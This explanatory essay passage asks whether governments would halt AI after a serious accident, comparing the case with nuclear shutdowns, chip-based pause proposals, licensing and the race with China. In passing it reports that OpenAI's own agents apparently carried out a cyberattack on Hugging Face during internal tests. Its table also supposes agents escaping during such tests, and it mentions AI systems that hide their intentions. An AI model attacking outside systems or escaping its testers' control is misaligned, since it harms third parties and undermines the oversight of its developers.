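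President Trump did not agree to a slowdown. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Axios reported that executives knew regulation had no chance of passing for the time being.

About ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the main result in Washington was a voluntary accord, whereas by the same point after Fukushima, Germany had eight reactors off the grid and was about to announce its phase-out. However, hardly anyone outside the industry had lost anything in the attack, so we can't infer much from the weak response about how governments would react to a week without banking.

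Hinton compared the incidents of the summer to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. If he is right, the industry may respond by policing itself. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, the policy scholar David Victor explains that American reactor owners realised after that accident that the public would judge them all by the worst of them. They set up peer inspections, at first informal and non-binding, that covered every commercial reactor in North America. In October, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* urged AI companies to regulate themselves similarly. Self-regulation could make a serious accident less likely. It would also give companies something to cite when politicians ask whether a halt is necessary.

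### Does AI meet the conditions that stopped the reactors?

Distrust of the people in charge is the condition AI most clearly meets. Hinton said he does not trust Altman at all, and that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but care more about money. Axios described the public as already wary and expected a first serious accident to turn people further against AI, against its best-known executives, and against Trump for his reluctance to regulate it. But distrust kept Japan's reactors off because governors had to agree to each restart and answer to voters for it. No elected official has to approve an AI model in this way, so distrust of AI companies does not have the same direct effect.

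Organised opposition to AI exists but has far less power than the German Greens. PJ Media mentions Democratic proposals to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or to pause advanced AI development. But companies see the Democrats as divided, and no party with a chance of governing has made stopping AI its main cause. The German anti-nuclear movement grew out of local disputes about particular building sites, and disputes over data centres could perhaps play the same role, though the process took decades in Germany.

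Some AI companies are asking for restraint themselves, unlike the German and Japanese utilities, which fought to keep their reactors. If AI companies support limits after an accident, politicians will face less resistance. But each company mainly wants limits that also bind its rivals, and Amodei asked for slower development, which would not require withdrawing Claude from its users.

Governments mostly lack a ready legal plan for halting AI. In 2011 Merkel's government could fall back on a phase-out law that it had weakened only months before. The closest thing to a shared plan for AI in the United States is a proposal to require a "kill switch" in advanced systems, which has bipartisan support and some backing from industry. Experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. The proposal also leaves open when a government would use the switch and what would happen afterwards.

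More than two dozen researchers proposed a more detailed plan in early October 2026. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them describe a development pause of about ten years that works through hardware:

1. Manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models.
2. They make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run a finished model but are of little practical use for training one.
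3. The chips could be set to run only models that someone has approved.

Under the plan, people could keep using existing AI while its development stopped, which would avoid the worst harms of a deployment halt. But stopping production of training chips wouldn't disable those already in data centres, so somebody would have to control them too, at least until they became obsolete. Although the plan is only a working paper, it would give a government that wanted to act quickly after an accident something to start from. According to Axios, AI companies want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe, so the plan that is ready by then may be one they helped to write.

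State and local officials in America also have little power to stop an AI model from operating. Governors have no say over the models, and when local authorities refuse to allow a new data centre, existing models keep running. The federal government has more direct power, as its June order against Fable 5 showed. Although Trump opposes slowing the industry, his administration might still halt a particular model.

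AI models stay on by default, and some people want to change that rule. One of the so-called godfathers of AI said it should be treated like other critical technologies, such as medicine or aviation (Rao, 2026, *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*). OpenAI's former safety lead wants AI regulated like nuclear power plants, with slow and careful planning before each release (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

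New medicines stay off the market until a regulator approves them. If AI had the same rule, a regulator who became more cautious after an accident could stop new releases by approving nothing. The regulator could also shut down existing models by refusing to renew their licences, provided the licences expired. Suppose licences last 12 months and their expiry dates are spread evenly over the year. If the regulator renews none of them after an accident, a twelfth of the licensed models would shut down each month, leaving three quarters running after three months and half after six. Users would have time to adapt, as they did in Japan, and no politician would have to order a shutdown. This may be the most realistic way to halt deployment broadly, but it requires a licensing law that the United States doesn't have.

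The German and Swedish cases also suggest that a government is more likely to act if it soon faces an important election. If the AI insiders are right about the next six to twelve months, the accident will happen in 2027, well before the US presidential election of November 2028. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, elects its legislature in November 2027, but that election would put much less pressure on a president than the Baden-Württemberg state election put on Merkel.

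### A rival might keep going

When Germany closed its reactors, France gained a customer for its electricity but no power over Germany. If the United States stopped developing AI while China continued, however, China might gain a military and economic advantage. Just Security, a law and policy website, warned in 2025 that a single large AI disaster could stall American innovation and leave the country behind its competitors.

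How long a company can pause without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. If an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and they keep advancing at the same speed, a four-month pause would cut its lead to two months, and a ten-month pause would put it four months behind. The lead may already be small. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that the latest model from the Chinese company Zhipu closed the gap with the top American models. A long pause by one country therefore looks unlikely, whatever the public thinks.

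American technology companies have used this argument to avoid regulation for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. The companies' self-interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it could still be true.

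A better reply is that both countries might agree to stop. President Xi Jinping called for international cooperation on AI in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thinks his wording could indicate growing concern about unpredictable AI systems, though Chinese officials seem to understand human control more broadly than Western researchers who worry about superintelligence. A cyberattack that damaged banks in both countries would also give them a shared reason to act.

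But the history of nuclear weapons suggests that agreement could take a long time. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead, and China has recently seen calls for an AI slowdown in much the same way, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, 24 years after the American proposal. Governments would have to move much faster for an AI agreement to matter.

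The danger that a rival could take the lead is a much stronger objection to pausing AI development than to halting deployment. A country could withdraw a faulty system from public use and keep training its successor. That would still hurt its economy, but the country would not have to give up its technical lead.

### Copies and disputed causes

A government can close a nuclear reactor more easily than it can recall every copy of an AI model. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers its developer adjusts during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run a copy. Some developers publish their weights, and PJ Media argues that shutting down the leading companies would do no good because these freely available models are almost as powerful as theirs.

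Casper gave Shapira an example of this. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator with strong safeguards against fake pornography. Four months later another developer published Stable Diffusion, a comparable system that anyone could download. People then built communities and tools around openly available models to make fake pornography, and DALL-E 2's safeguards did little to prevent it.

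The reply is that a partial halt can still be useful. Large models need expensive hardware, so most businesses use them through a company's service, and a government can shut that service down. Casper himself thinks society should try to make AI disasters rarer and easier to survive, as it does with crime, and shouldn't expect to prevent all of them. The problem is worse if the halt is meant to stop cyberattacks, because criminals would keep their copies while defenders of banks and power grids would lose a tool they use to find weaknesses.

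People may also disagree about whether AI caused an accident. Everyone could see that reactors had exploded at Fukushima. If a payment system fails, investigators have to find out whether somebody attacked it, whether the attacker used AI, and whose model it was. Nautilus reported in autumn 2026 that failures of air traffic control, banking and other systems had raised fears of AI-powered attacks, but such fears aren't evidence of what caused the failures. A company under suspicion could blame the victim's poor security or a foreign government, and the public could lose interest before the dispute was settled.

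Even when everyone knows which model caused an accident, nobody may be able to explain its behaviour. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that developers grow AI systems instead of designing each part, so they can't see exactly what went wrong inside one. It concludes that society isn't ready to make full use of a warning.

Governments can act without knowing the exact cause of an accident. Germany closed reactors even though its experts considered a similar tsunami there practically impossible. Investigators can also sometimes identify the source of an AI attack quickly. About a week after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the agents itself, which made the attack easier to trace. An attack by an unknown group using a copied model would be much harder to trace.

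### Why AI could be easier to stop

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres and specialised chips. According to the chip proposal, several steps in the chip supply chain have close to a single supplier. To halt AI, a government would therefore have to control far fewer places than it would to stop people using cars or guns.

But governments that are able to stop a few companies may not be willing to. According to PJ Media, more than a trillion dollars has gone into building AI infrastructure, and an abrupt stop would endanger the world economy. A few rich companies can also lobby more easily than thousands of small ones. The utilities were also large and well connected, but their influence did not save the German reactors.

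Halting AI also requires no dismantling, so a government can agree to a halt without giving up the technology for good. This makes a halt easier both to begin and to end. A new government could allow an AI model again within a day, and companies would have good reason to keep asking for this.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, who compared pausing AI with pausing electricity, warned in 2023 that people who ask for a short pause might get an indefinite one. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed expiry date, and he put the chance that society would impose one at 10% to 50%. Governments could choose it openly, keep extending a temporary pause (his example was Germany's three-month moratorium), or regulate AI so strictly that nobody could develop it in practice.

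He gave several reasons why a temporary pause might harden:

- Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, especially if the system might hide its intentions. If governments demand proof before they lift the pause, they may never get it.
- Chips would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, companies could suddenly train much more powerful models, so lifting the pause would look more dangerous the longer it lasted.
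- People with other motives, such as workers afraid for their jobs, might want to keep it.

Barnett considered this outcome harmful, partly out of fear that only a worldwide police state could enforce a pause for long, because governments would have to watch ever smaller computers. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. By one estimate, better methods for image recognition also halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued, the cost of a training run would fall by a factor of 2^(1/2.5 + 1/0.75), or about 3.3, each year. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000 after ten years. Enforcement would probably be easier than this calculation implies, though, because a pause would remove much of the money that pays for better chips and methods.

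The German case supports his argument less than it seems to. The moratorium ended on schedule, and the closures became permanent only because parliament could quickly return to an earlier phase-out plan. So a temporary pause can lead to a permanent one where a plan for a permanent halt already exists and has strong political support, but AI has no such plan yet.

Japan is the better example, though nobody there announced a pause. Its idle reactors could restart only with new approvals, and 15 years after the accident fewer than half of the operable ones had done so. This fits Barnett's point about proof. But the reactors that met the standards restarted, some within a few years. A pause is therefore more likely to become a lasting halt if it ends with an approval rather than on a set date, and much depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions for approval. OpenAI's training pauses ended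 within weeks, but OpenAI had set the conditions itself.

Barnett's critics usually accept that restrictions can last for decades but deny that this leads to disaster. American regulation made new reactors so expensive that companies built very few for over 40 years. Governments and researchers have also held back human cloning and the deliberate infection of volunteers in vaccine trials. Each restriction affected one field while the rest of the economy kept growing, and none required a police state. Other moratoriums ended, such as the one biologists imposed on themselves in 1974 for recombinant DNA experiments.

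The reply works well for a pause of ten or twenty years, as long as governments control the supply of chips. It is much weaker for a pause of centuries, since the examples go back only about 50 years. The examples also differ from AI because a country that did without new reactors had other ways to make electricity, and one that banned cloning gave up little of economic value. If AI becomes as valuable as Barnett expects, the temptation to break the rules will be far greater. That would also make a pause less likely to last long enough to become the permanent one he fears.

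### Would a halt hit the right target?

Germany's government chose the reactors for its moratorium mainly by age, and most of Japan's reactors shut down as their inspections came due. A government under pressure after an AI accident might also target whatever is easiest to identify, such as a famous chatbot or the company in the headlines.

| Possible accident | What people would notice | What would address the danger |
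|---|---|---|
| Agents escape during a company's internal tests | The company's public chatbot | Limits on its testing and training |
| Criminals attack a power grid with a copied model | AI in general | Better protection for the grid, limits on publishing weights |
| A widely used medical system misdiagnoses patients | That system | Withdrawing it |

In the first case, blocking the chatbot would annoy millions of people without stopping the tests. The Hugging Face attack was an accident of this kind, and a ban on ChatGPT would not have prevented it. In the second case, shutting down American companies' services would not affect the criminals' copy. Only in the third case would the obvious target for a shutdown be the system that caused the accident.

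A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online post about the effects of an AI disaster, compares the reaction to such a disaster with the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States tightened airport security and gave its intelligence agencies more money and power, but also fought a war in the wrong country. The commenter thinks a warning could slow AI down or speed it up. After a cyberattack, for instance, a government might decide it needs more capable AI for its defence.

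In a 2025 essay, Casper argued that a catastrophe is much more likely to come from people who ignore good safety practice than from people who follow it. If so, a broad halt would also seem poorly targeted, because it would punish careful companies along with the careless one. But in the first days after an accident, a government may not know which company was careless, and a short halt for everyone could give investigators time to find out.
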